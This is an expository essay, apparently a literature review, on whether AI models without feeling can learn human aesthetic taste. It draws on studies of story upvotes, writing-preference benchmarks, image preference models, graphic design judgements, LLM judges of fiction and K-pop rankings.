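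The gap means little if the worded criteria are poor. To find good ones, the team drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They also had language models look at texts and their outcomes, propose criteria that might explain why the outcomes differed, and propose more after seeing the cases the current set got wrong. They then estimated what further searching would add, with a method biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If 40% of the proposals in the last round were new, for example, the ratio of undiscovered to discovered criteria is 40 to 60, so the undiscovered ones should add at most about two-thirds of what the last round added. This assumes the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first.

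### Upvotes for stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories in response to prompts, and readers vote for the ones they like. The task is to predict from a story's text whether its votes put it in the popular or the unpopular group. The team kept all the stories for a prompt in the same data split, so no model was tested on a story whose prompt had appeared in its training data.

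They measured success by AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen popular story a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gets 1.

The program checks reached 0.609. Adding worded criteria raised this to 0.665, and the estimate for an endless supply of such criteria was only 0.668. The directly trained model reached 0.792. Since guessing already earns 0.5, Spangher and colleagues compare how far each predictor rises above that:

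share captured by stated criteria = (AUC with worded criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of directly trained model − 0.5)

For stories this is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is what the model learned from readers' votes and the worded criteria missed.

Some of that 43% may have little to do with taste. A story posted at a busy hour gets more votes, and a model might pick up traces of the hour in the text. The team therefore looked for spurious cues, features that predict votes without reflecting the quality of the writing. To test their procedure, they planted fake cues, such as a footnote mark added to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected them. For stories, they listed 70 cues, including posting time, blank lines and the number of quotation marks, and subtracted the part of the directly trained model's score that these cues could predict. This lowered the AUC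 from 0.792 to 0.737, which raises the share captured by stated criteria to about 70%.

The subtraction probably removes too much, because a longer story can also be better, and one of the 70 cues is choppy paragraphing, which readers might well like or dislike for its own sake. Another way to make the comparison fair is to let the worded predictor use the spurious cues too. That raised its AUC only to about 0.69, still 0.10 below the directly trained model.

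The gap doesn't seem to come from badly applied criteria either. On most of the tasks where the team checked, better judges, better instructions and more criteria would together have added 0.01 or 0.02, although in peer review better instructions alone added as much as 0.05. Combining the criteria in more flexible ways didn't help. But no editor or critic wrote criteria specifically for these tasks, and an experienced fiction editor might have put into words some of what the collected criteria missed.

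### Jokes, editors' picks and crowds

The size of the gap varies a great deal from task to task. These AUCs are from before the subtraction of spurious cues:

| Outcome to predict | Program checks | With worded criteria | Trained directly | Share captured by stated criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 57% |
| Upvotes for jokes | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 85% |
| Votes for answers to maths questions | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 74% |
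| A guest editor's picks among very short stories | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | All, but the signal is weak |

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate, but it turned out to be one of the easiest. Two of the best criteria for jokes were whether the joke misdirects the listener before a reveal and whether people would share it. The second criterion leaves much of the knowledge needed to apply it unstated. A person asked to score a joke for shareability would have to rely on their own sense of what people pass on, and a language model relies on everything it has read. The 85% is therefore specific to judges that already know a lot about jokes.

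The editor's picks come from the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short fiction. Here the worded criteria did slightly better than the directly trained model, so there was no gap. This does not show that expert taste in fiction is easy to put into words, because no predictor got far above chance, which left little room for a gap to appear. There were also only 1,568 stories, all of which had already made an expert's longlist.

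Subtracting the spurious cues also weakens the claim that gaps exist in every field. Spangher and colleagues did this for thirteen tasks, and the directly trained model still outscored the worded criteria in only three: upvotes for stories, citations of research papers, and a task about public comments on regulations, where the difference was within the noise. For jokes, its AUC fell to 0.641, below the worded criteria's 0.721. They regard the ten failures as uninformative because the subtraction removes real quality along with the cues. That is a fair reading, but it means the story result is better supported than most of the others.

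They also report that gaps are larger where more people take part in a judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This would fit the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between bodily tacit knowledge and a collective kind that a group holds and its members absorb by taking part. If the unstated part of taste is mostly collective, a model could absorb it from the group's records without a body. The correlation is weak support for this, though. As the team notes in its appendix, it mostly reflects larger gaps for crowd votes than for editors' picks, and the two differ in many ways besides the number of people.

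One of those differences is that a crowd can contain several groups with different tastes. The team tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums for longer writing. A single predictor using criteria stated in words scored 0.606 across all four forums, against 0.889 for the directly trained model. When the team fitted the same criteria to each forum separately, the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what had seemed impossible to put into words was therefore aMatter of moderators in different forums giving the stated criteria different weight. Fitting the criteria separately for each genre left the gap in the story votes almost unchanged, so the same explanation doesn't work there.

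### What the unstated part might be

For each task, two people read 50 texts that scored highly under the directly trained model but not under the worded criteria, and described what set them apart. In 62% of the texts they pointed to something in the writing itself, most often its clarity or a twist. In 22% they pointed to how the text compared with others of its kind, usually its novelty. They could name these qualities but often had trouble defining them.

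People experience novelty as a feeling, but a model might detect it in another way. A reader who has met the same twist forty times is bored by it, while a model trained on the forum's stories might only register that the story resembles many that got few votes. Spangher and colleagues ran a crude test of this by telling the worded predictor how readers had received the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46% of the gap for citations of research papers, 12% for stories and none for jokes. The test matched stories by the words they share, which is a poor way to recognise a stale plot, so a better method may close more of the story gap, most of which remains unexplained.

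The team say that they measured gaps but have not established that these are tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds. They argue by elimination, because the gaps remained after they tried more criteria, better judges and better statistics. They don't separate bodily from collective knowledge, and they don't claim that the directly trained model has learned everything that people know but can't say. A felt component could lie in what the model learned, in what it missed, or in both.

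### Choosing by stated criteria

The gap affects which works a model picks. For story prompts with several human-written responses, the team compared the worded predictor's top choice with the directly trained model's. When the two choices differed and one was a story that readers favoured, the directly trained model had picked it about three times in five.

They then tested the effect of selecting machine-written stories by stated criteria alone, as a developer might. For each prompt, they had three language models write eighteen stories under six kinds of instruction, such as to be literary or to write like someone replying on a phone, and added the human stories for the same prompt. Each predictor ranked the whole pool. The directly trained model's top-ranked story came, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the worded predictor's ranking. The worded predictor's top-ranked story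 came at only about the 60th percentile of the directly trained model's ranking, where a random story would average about the 50th. Selecting by stated criteria therefore lost most of what the directly trained model had learned from readers, while selecting with that model kept more of the stated criteria.

Among the stories written for a prompt about a necromancer, the worded predictor ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice highest. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it had top marks for escalation and payoff but none for voice. The directly trained model gave a higher rank to a first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff. Across 7,236 generated stories, the directly trained model tended to rank stories higher when they had rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

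Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence is limited. No reader judged the generated stories, so the directly trained model may be wrong about them. The team also did not train a generator against either predictor, which would have been a harder test than choosing from about twenty stories.

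### A test without training on the judges' choices

WritingPreferenceBench, released in 2025 and revised in January 2026, gives a much less favourable picture of models' taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell good writing from competent writing when neither contains mistakes. They had 20 language models respond to prompts in genres from poetry to advertising, and discarded about 15% of the responses for errors of grammar, fact or instruction-following. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

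Four standard reward models picked the better response 52.7% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Fourteen language models that chose between the two responses directly were right 53.9% of the time. Machines wrote both texts in every pair, so language models' tendency to favour machine-written stories over human ones can't explain these results.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides, did far better, with an accuracy of 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general, and concludes that subjective taste may require explicit reasoning. But the other two reasoning reward models scored between 50% and 63%. The better of them got 62.5% in English, about the same as the 62.6% for RM-Mistral-7B, a standard reward model that does no reasoning. Among the language models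 that chose directly, those built to reason did no better than the rest. The paper doesn't establish what made RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B more accurate.

Another reason for caution is that the table of reward-model scores probably contains a copying error. The English rows for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-27B agree to a tenth of a percentage point in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other, yet give the same average. Two models from different developers, one nearly four times the size of the other, are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. Leaving out the suspect row would raise the average for standard reward models only from 52.7% to 53.5%, but the probable error undermines the paper's claim that larger models do no better, because Skywork-Gemma-27B is the only large reward model in the comparison. AceMath-7B is also a model for judging mathematics, so its failure on fiction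 is not very surprising.

The matching for length seems to have been loose as well. In English, the lengths of the preferred responses had a standard deviation of about 1,800, against about 600 for the rejected ones, and these should be close if the pairs were matched. The paper also stresses that models' scores vary widely between genres, but some genres contain very few pairs. The scores for Chinese poetry mostly move in steps of one-eleventh, which suggests about eleven pairs, so AceMath's 18.2% there would be two right answers out of eleven.

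Later models have improved on these averages only a little. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a sample of 263 pairs from the benchmark, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 was right 52.7% of the time, Kimi-K2.6 55.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The best score, 63.9%, came from the smaller and older Qwen3-32B when it reasoned before answering. A written rubric helped only GPT-5.2, which rose to 57.2%. In the other seven cases it made no difference or slightly lowered the score, which is roughly what we would expect if the annotators' taste went beyond their stated criteria. The study did not retest the model that had scored 81.8%, and its results do not cover the more capable models that have come out since.

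Ying and colleagues tested existing models without training them on the annotators' choices, whereas the model that did well on Reddit stories had trained on about 77,000 of them with their outcomes. A newcomer to a literary magazine might have excellent taste and still guess badly which submissions its editors will like, but would improve after seeing a few hundred of their decisions. The low scores therefore show that general training doesn't give most models these annotators' taste, but not whether the models could learn it.

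### When stated reasons and scores come apart

If people can put only part of their taste into words, a model's explanations may also be a poor guide to how it judges. *What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) tested this on DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Given 30 texts ranging from Nobel laureates' novels to anonymous forum posts, the model often praised the better ones for their precise vocabulary. Moëll then took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and spoiled each in several ways. For example, the opening of Morrison's *Beloved* calls a house spiteful and full of a baby's venom, and the version with simpler vocabulary calls it mean and full of a baby's anger.

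If word choice mattered as much to the scores as the model's reasoning implied, simplifying the vocabulary should have lowered them sharply. Over five runs, it lowered them by an average of only 0.41 points out of ten. Breaking up the sentence structure lowered them by 2.8 points, and rewriting the passage in a neutral voice lowered them by 2.3. The effect of voice varied widely by author, from 5.7 points for Woolf to 0.4 for Orwell. In a single exploratory run with a second model, QwQ, simpler vocabulary also lowered the score by only 0.40 points.

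The comparison has weaknesses. Moëll made the changes by hand, and swapping a few adjectives may damage a passage less than chopping up every sentence. The passages are famous, and the model sometimes named the author in its reasoning, so it may have kept crediting Morrison for words that had been removed. There was also no human comparison group, and human readers might have accepted "mean" for "spiteful" too. Even so, a reader of the model's explanations would have been wrong about what changed its scores.

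People's stated reasons can also differ from what led to their verdicts. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which markers and reviewers reached an overall judgement and then used the official criteria to justify it. An editor asked why she rejected a story may sincerely give a reason that had little to do with the decision. A mismatch between a model's reasons and its verdicts is therefore no sign that it lacks feeling. But it does cast doubt on the idea that one reward model was so accurate because it wrote out its reasoning, since that reasoning may not determine its choice.

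### What becomes of the feeling view's prediction

In its simplest form, the prediction was that an unfeeling model would do poorly on unstated taste even after training on people's choices. The story votes count against this. A fairly small language model learned something about readers' preferences that a long search for worded criteria had missed, and it kept an advantage after a harsh correction for spurious cues. Its AUC was still rising by roughly 0.03 with each doubling of the training set when the data ran out. These results fit the learned-prediction view, which implies that models should do well when trained on choices and worse when given stated criteria. They also fit the functional view if training on votes gave the model some working counterpart of liking, but none of these experiments tested for one.

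A defender of the feeling view could say that the model learned only the unstated preferences that don't depend on feeling, such as those for clarity or for the habits of a particular forum. This may be true, but it gives up the inference that made Poincaré's remark seem relevant: if people can't state a preference, only feeling can detect it. If a model without feelings can learn some unstated preferences, the defender needs another way to identify the ones it can't learn.

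The defender could also point to the model's remaining errors. With an AUC of 0.792, it ranks the less popular story higher about one time in five. Nobody knows how many of these errors a better judge could avoid, because the forum records only total votes, which depend partly on luck and timing. Peer review allows a rough comparison with human judges, since each paper has several reviewers. The average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, while the directly trained model reached 0.777. But the reviewers' advantage need not come from feeling, because their recommendations help determine the decision.

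The WritingPreferenceBench results fit the feeling view better, since most models score little above chance once the obvious errors are gone. But the feeling view and the learned-prediction view both predict low scores for models that have never seen the annotators' choices. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to collect tens of thousands of these expert comparisons, train a model on them, and measure how often a new expert agrees with the old ones. If the experts agreed on 80% of pairs and the trained model stayed near 55%, that would be the first good evidence for the feeling view from taste that people cannot put into words.

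## Where model judgements depart from human taste, and what causes the gaps

Lack of feeling is only one possible reason a model's judgement differs from a person's. The developers may have asked the wrong people, or averaged the ratings of people whose tastes conflict. They may have trained the model to answer a different question from the one its users are asking. Someone may have optimised an image generator for the model's score so heavily that high scores were no longer a good guide to human taste. The model may also fail to pick up details in the image or sound. These causes need different remedies, so one way to tell them apart is to ask what would close the gap.

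| Cause | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| Choice of raters | Training on choices by the people whose taste matters |
| Averaging of tastes | A separate model for each person or group |
| Training target | Asking raters the question the model will later have to answer |
| Optimisation | Optimising less hard, or collecting new human choices about the optimised works |
| Poor perception | A model that takes in more of the work |
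| Missing feeling | None of the above |

### Pictures that are unattractive on purpose

The image preference model HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI-generated images can score around 10 to 15. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example to illustrate a bias against art that breaks with conventional beauty. The score alone is weak evidence, because preference models learn from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, which makes comparing scores across prompts doubtful. Also, no one asked people to choose between *The Scream* and a polished AI image. HPSv3 clearly departs from the judgement of the critics and curators who made the painting famous, but a random sample of the public might prefer the polished image too.

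Guo and colleagues' main experiment is more informative. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions to include qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Ten image generators each made a picture from every original caption and another from its rewrite. Guo and colleagues gave the preference models both pictures with the rewritten caption, so the unattractive picture was usually the right choice. They used a large vision-language model to determine which picture fitted the caption better, and its judgements agreed closely with people's.

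The AUC in this test is the chance that a model favours the unattractive picture more strongly when that picture is the better match for the caption than when it isn't.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 0.888 |
| CLIP | No | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.709 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.385 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that HPSv3's choices were not random. It favoured the supposedly unattractive picture more when that picture was the worse fit, probably because generators that fail to make a picture ugly tend to make it attractive instead.

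CLIP and BLIP learned to match pictures with text, and developers built several preference models on top of them, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1. All three did worse on this test than CLIP and BLIP. If the prompts had been too hard to understand, CLIP and BLIP should have failed too. Training on preferences therefore seems to have weakened an ability the models already had. Guo and colleagues don't include HPSv3 among the preference models built on CLIP and BLIP, so the argument applies to it only by analogy.

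This comparison tests whether a model can pick the picture that fits a request, which is what CLIP and BLIP learned to do. They do not judge beauty. A perfect judge of beauty who ignored the request would do terribly, because they would pick the prettier picture every time. So the test shows that general attractiveness outweighs the user's request in HPSv3's scores, but not that HPSv3 is wrong about which picture most people would find more attractive. Guo and colleagues accept this. They say that the models do what their developers intended and that the intention is the problem, so their objection is about what models *should* match.

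In a second test, the researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping everything else as similar as they could. Given a caption that described the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, where chance would give 50%. A lack of felt experience alone can't explain these results, because other models that also lack it did much better. BLIP scored 96%, 79% and 95%, and the older preference model HPSv2 scored 70%, 64% and 88%. HPSv3 seems to have learned that people like smiles, and to apply this even when the user has asked for a different expression.

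The way HPSv3's developers chose raters and pairs may have made this bias worse. According to Guo and colleagues, almost 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. To qualify, raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time. The developers then trained only on pairs for which their confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Requiring agreement with artists is not obviously a mistake, since it should bring the raters a little closer to Hume's true judges. The filter on pairs is harder to defend for this purpose, because it removes pictures that divide people, as deliberately ugly ones are very likely to do. Nobody has retrained HPSv3 without the filter, though, so we don't know how much of the bias it explains.

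Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs that seemed rough on purpose, with blur, grain or extreme exposure, from a photography dataset. For each one, they had a generator make a clean picture of the same content. HPSv3 scored both pictures against a prompt that asked for the rough style. It gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, and 13.2 more where the photograph imitated damaged or degraded film. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, a 5.9-point lead predicts that more than 99% of people would choose the clean picture. The researchers did not ask any people to choose, but taste is rarely that one-sided. The designers whom Zhu and colleagues studied were unanimous on only about one pair in six.

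HPSv3 gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, which would put them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators. To rule out poor perception as the cause, Guo and colleagues tested whether BLIP could match the paintings to their captions. It did so almost perfectly, scoring 0.996, against 0.086 when the captions were shuffled. This shows the captions were accurate, but it is weak evidence about HPSv3's perception because it comes from a different model.

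Optimisation can turn a mild bias in a score into a strong one in a generator. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev trained to score well on HPSv2.1 and on CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt. When Guo and colleagues asked for angry faces, BLIP rated the match at 0.51 for Flux Dev but 0.27 for DanceFlux. For happy faces, the match improved from 0.50 to 0.61. When users asked DanceFlux for an unattractive picture, about 64% of the results fitted the request no better than a picture made from the plain caption. Flux Krea, another relative, scored 0.65 on angry faces. Its developers had tuned it to their own team's taste instead of an average, which suggests that averaging contributes to the bias, but they also started from a rawer model, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

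### A museum scored by photographers' taste

The LAION aesthetics predictor scores a picture without reading any prompt. It has been very influential because developers trained the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures it had selected. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern painting.

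At the museum, European paintings had the highest median score, at 5.73, and Greek and Roman art the lowest, at 4.29. Five of the nineteen departments supplied 97% of the images that scored 6 or more. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas scored that high. On WikiArt, the median was 5.89 for Impressionism and 5.87 for realism, compared with 5.50 for Cubism and 4.96 for Abstract Expressionism. Researchers often treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image. Of 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, 208 passed it, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479.

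Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings behind the model mostly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. The choice of raters is therefore a natural explanation, and it is supported by another of their findings, about the 1.2 billion or so web images that the model had selected at a lower threshold. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score above 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. This pattern seems to have little to do with artistic merit and could easily reflect what a particular group of people enjoy looking at.

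But the audit can't show that different raters would have produced different scores, and part of the museum result probably has another cause. A museum photographs a Greek vase to record it, often against a plain background. A photographer could fairly give that photograph a low mark while admiring the vase. The low scores for pottery, armour and sculpture may reflect the training target, which was the appeal of an image, more than anyone's taste in pottery.

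The paintings are a cleaner case, but the audit includes no human ratings, so it isn't clear whose taste the model's scores conflict with. They plainly conflict with the views of art historians, who value Picasso far above Cortès. They may not conflict with the taste of the general public, and people agree so little about art that the public may have no single view to match.

### Designers who barely agree with one another

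In a comparison of graphic design judgements that Zhu and colleagues published in May 2026, nine existing systems agreed with the majority of five professional designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time. Six were vision-language models that chose between two designs, and three were scoring models. The LAION predictor came last. It did especially badly, at 41.1%, on whether a design correctly included the words the client had asked for, because it isn't given the brief.

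Part of the gap between models and designers may reflect disagreement among the designers themselves. Each designer ranked four designs for every brief. Zhu and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau between two designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for whether the requested words appeared correctly. The same calculation gave 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for film ratings and 0.30 for people comparing typical photographic AI-generated pictures.

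Two rankings with a tau of t put a fraction (1 + t)/2 of pairs in the same order, so these figures mean that two designers agree on about 55% of pairs for colour harmony and 61% for the requested words. A model that agreed with the majority 54% of the time would predict the panel's judgements poorly, but a second designer would not predict them very well either.

There is no sign that averaging the designers' preferences is the main cause of the poor results. Averaging could explain them if the designers fell into camps with opposite tastes, since the majority verdict would then be a compromise that suited nobody. Such camps should produce cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, more often than random voting does. On all nine criteria, cycles were at least slightly rarer than under random voting. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking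 with a lot of individual noise, though a small camp would be easy to miss with five designers on each panel.

Some of the disagreement between models and designers comes from the position of the designs rather than from taste. The researchers showed each pair to the vision-language models in both orders, and in 44% to 87% of pairs the models chose the same position both times, regardless of which design was there. When a model chose the same design both times, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. Those pairs may have been easier, so this range probably overstates the models' agreement with designers. Larger versions of one model, Qwen3-VL, were less affected by position but agreed with the designers no more often overall.

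The choice of raters and the training target explain much of the remaining gap. The three scoring models were trained on other people's preferences, mostly about photographic images, while designers care about things like type and layout. The small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' own rankings did better and agreed with the panel about as often as another designer would.

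The hardest evidence against that network comes from the pairs on which all five designers agreed, where it was right only 65% of the time. That looks bad, but even another designer would not score 100%. Pick one designer at random and look only at cases where the other four agree. These come from all of the unanimous pairs (17.3% of the total) and from one in five of the four-to-one splits (36.1%), so the share in which the fifth designer also agrees is

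0.173 / (0.173 + 0.361/5) ≈ 0.71

A newcomer should do slightly better than 71% when five designers agree instead of four. The network therefore falls short by about six percentage points, or slightly more, on the clearest cases. The small training set and the image encoder, which the researchers left unchanged, may each account for part of the gap.

### Stories that machines wrote

For fiction, the gap between model and human judgements is related to who wrote the work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a hundred stories from the forum r/WritingPrompts with a hundred that five language models wrote from other prompts on the same forum. A total of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. So did Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that had written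 none of them.

| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Model judge: human stories | Model judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories similarly, with statistically significant differences only on authenticity and elaboration, where the machine stories scored higher. The model judge scored the machine stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every machine story full marks on six of them. Averaged over the eleven qualities, the machine stories led by about 0.14 points in people's ratings and 0.40 in the judge's.

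The bias is less uniform than this suggests. For overall creativity, the machines led by 0.11 in people's ratings and by 0.10 in the judge's. Only the judge's difference is statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied. Giving nearly everything a 5 also leaves the judge no room to show how strongly it prefers something, so its true bias could be larger than the scores indicate.

The human side of the comparison is also weak, with only about 2.2 ratings per story. Over 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in either language, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Many raters may therefore have compared machine writing with machine translation, which could have hidden a real difference in either direction.

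The judge may have been favouring text that was statistically familiar, though it could not have been favouring its own work. Tutone and colleagues measured how predictable each story was to the language model, word by word. The more predictable a story was, the higher the judge tended to score it on every quality, including novelty and originality. Language models learn from similar text in similar ways, so one model's prose is likely to be predictable to another. Predicting text is the wrong training target for recognising originality, and here that training seems to interfere with the task.

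On the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had essentially no correlation with people's (0.01), compared with 0.31 for elaboration. Missing feeling seems a more natural explanation for surprise than for the other qualities, because readers recognize a surprising twist by being surprised. But the low correlation could also come from disagreement among the raters, since no judge could match ratings that don't agree with each other. With about two raters per story, we can't tell how well one person's surprise predicts another's.

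The bias also appears to depend on which model does the judging. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two model judges with two human annotators who agreed closely with each other. GPT-4o tended to score machine-written texts above human ones and matched the annotators less well, once ranking texts in roughly the opposite order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them well on every criterion. If a lack of feeling caused the bias, both judges should have shown it, unless one has feelings that the other lacks, which nobody has given a reason to believe. Differences in training are a much simpler explanation.

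### Nonsense that sounds literary

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether models can tell good prose from prose that only sounds good. He published his first experiment in August 2025 and later retested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made the text steadily stranger by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of ten.

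The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, whether or not they reasoned before answering. One of the most extreme versions, which includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void", got a high rating. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's assessment of it.

This is very close to how Sibley's insensitive man should fail. He knows which features usually go with good writing, such as bodily images, unusual words and a dark mood, but he cannot tell that here they produce nonsense. One might think a reader with any feeling for language would notice at once. After the first experiment, Heilig found that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. This also fits, because learning to spot particular phrases would not enable a model to spot the next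 piece of nonsense.

However, the tests as reported include no human ratings, so they show that the models rated nonsense highly, but not how far this departs from human taste. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that he wasn't sure people are so very different. Readers who see a nonsensical sentence in a respected poetry magazine might also give it the benefit of the doubt.

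The training target and optimisation could also explain the result. People rarely publish deliberate nonsense made of literary vocabulary, so a model would rarely have seen anyone reject it. And if developers use one model's ratings to train another, the second model learns to produce whatever the first one overrates. Heilig warns about this and reports finding such effects passed on in his own tests. If people reliably rejected the nonsense, it would be useful to train a model on their verdicts and test it on a new kind of nonsense. If the model rejected that too, this would be evidence against lack of feeling as the cause.

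### Models that agree about videos but not songs

Agreement among many models is not necessarily a sign of good taste. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement on 373 songs and 278 official music videos by fourteen K-pop girl groups. The models compared pairs of works by the same group, in both orders, and the video models watched without sound. The models were instructed to act as devoted fans of the group but to judge by craft and not simply by nostalgia or hype, which excluded a good part of what real fans respond to.

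Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Across the fourteen groups it ranged from 0.47 to 0.77 for video and from 0.14 to 0.43 for audio. These numbers are not directly comparable, because there were 28 model configurations for video and only six for audio, and even random rankings produce an average W of 1/m when there are m judges. The average correlation between two judges makes a fairer comparison:

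average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

This gives 0.45 to 0.76 for video and −0.04 to 0.31 for audio, so the contrast is larger than it first appears.

Part of the agreement on video comes from the choice of models. Of the 28 configurations, 24 belong to the Qwen and InternVL lines, and many differ only in size or in whether they reason before answering. But models from different developers also agreed strongly. On audio, even closely related models disagreed. Two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one with reasoning and one without, produced song rankings with an average correlation of −0.09.

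The study has no human ratings, so agreement among the models doesn't show that they track human taste. Its only audience data are YouTube view counts for three of the groups, taken about a week after release. The models' combined video rankings correlated with views at 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, and only the aespa correlation remained significant after Wang and colleagues corrected for testing three groups. Views also depend on promotion, and a company that spends heavily on a video probably spends heavily on advertising it. Models that had only learned to recognise expensive production could therefore agree with one another and predict views, even if their rankings had little to do with what fans enjoy.

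Disagreement between models is more informative here than agreement, because two uncorrelated rankings can't both correlate with the same human ranking at more than about 0.71. So some of the audio models' rankings of these songs must differ a fair amount from any given listener's, or from the average listener's. The most likely cause is poor perception of the music. The six audio configurations come from only two model families, and a ranking that changes completely between versions of one model is unlikely to reflect a stable grasp of the music. Listeners may also disagree about which of a group's songs are best, in which case the models would have little shared taste to match.

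### What missing feeling would look like

A lack of feeling is the explanation left when the others fail, so the first sign of its effect would be a gap that remains after developers fix the other causes. They would have to train a capable model on many choices that the right people made in answer to the right question, and the model would still have to do clearly worse than another person from the same group.

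The gap should also appear in every system that lacks feeling, however its developers trained it, though the systems need not make the same mistakes. If feeling were the only way to tell which of two songs is better, models without it might all guess, and their rankings would disagree much as the K-pop audio rankings do. But a single system without feeling that did well would show that feeling isn't necessary.

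If a lack of feeling causes the gap, the gap should be larger for judgements that depend more on feeling. An unfeeling model might match people on whether a poster is legible but fail on whether a song is moving, even when people agree equally well about both. People whose feelings are dulled should also make some of the same mistakes as the model. Comparing them with the model would be especially valuable because they have normal perception and have lived among the same works as everyone else.

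None of the cases comes close to showing all of this. The biases in HPSv3 and in the judge of short stories vary between systems, though none has been shown to feel anything. A small network trained on the designers' own choices came near the level of another designer. Nobody has compared the LAION predictor's scores for paintings, or the models' rankings of K-pop songs, with ordinary people's ratings of the same works. The models that scored near chance on WritingPreferenceBench had not been trained on its annotators' choices. The models' scores for Heilig's nonsense are the best evidence of a failure caused by a lack of feeling, because the nonsense has the signs of good writing without its effect. But his retest covered only one company's models, and we don't know how people would have scored the same sentences.

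This isn't evidence that feeling makes no difference, because most of these studies could not have detected a difference. Even a gap with all these features would leave open whether the system needed feeling itself or only something else that does what feeling does in a person.

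## What bodily feeling adds to aesthetic judgement

People often describe beauty in bodily terms, saying that a view took their breath away or a song gave them chills. Psychologists call the sensing of the body's internal state, such as a quickening heartbeat, interoception. If these sensations help people judge beauty, a language model should judge it less well, because it has no heart or lungs to sense.

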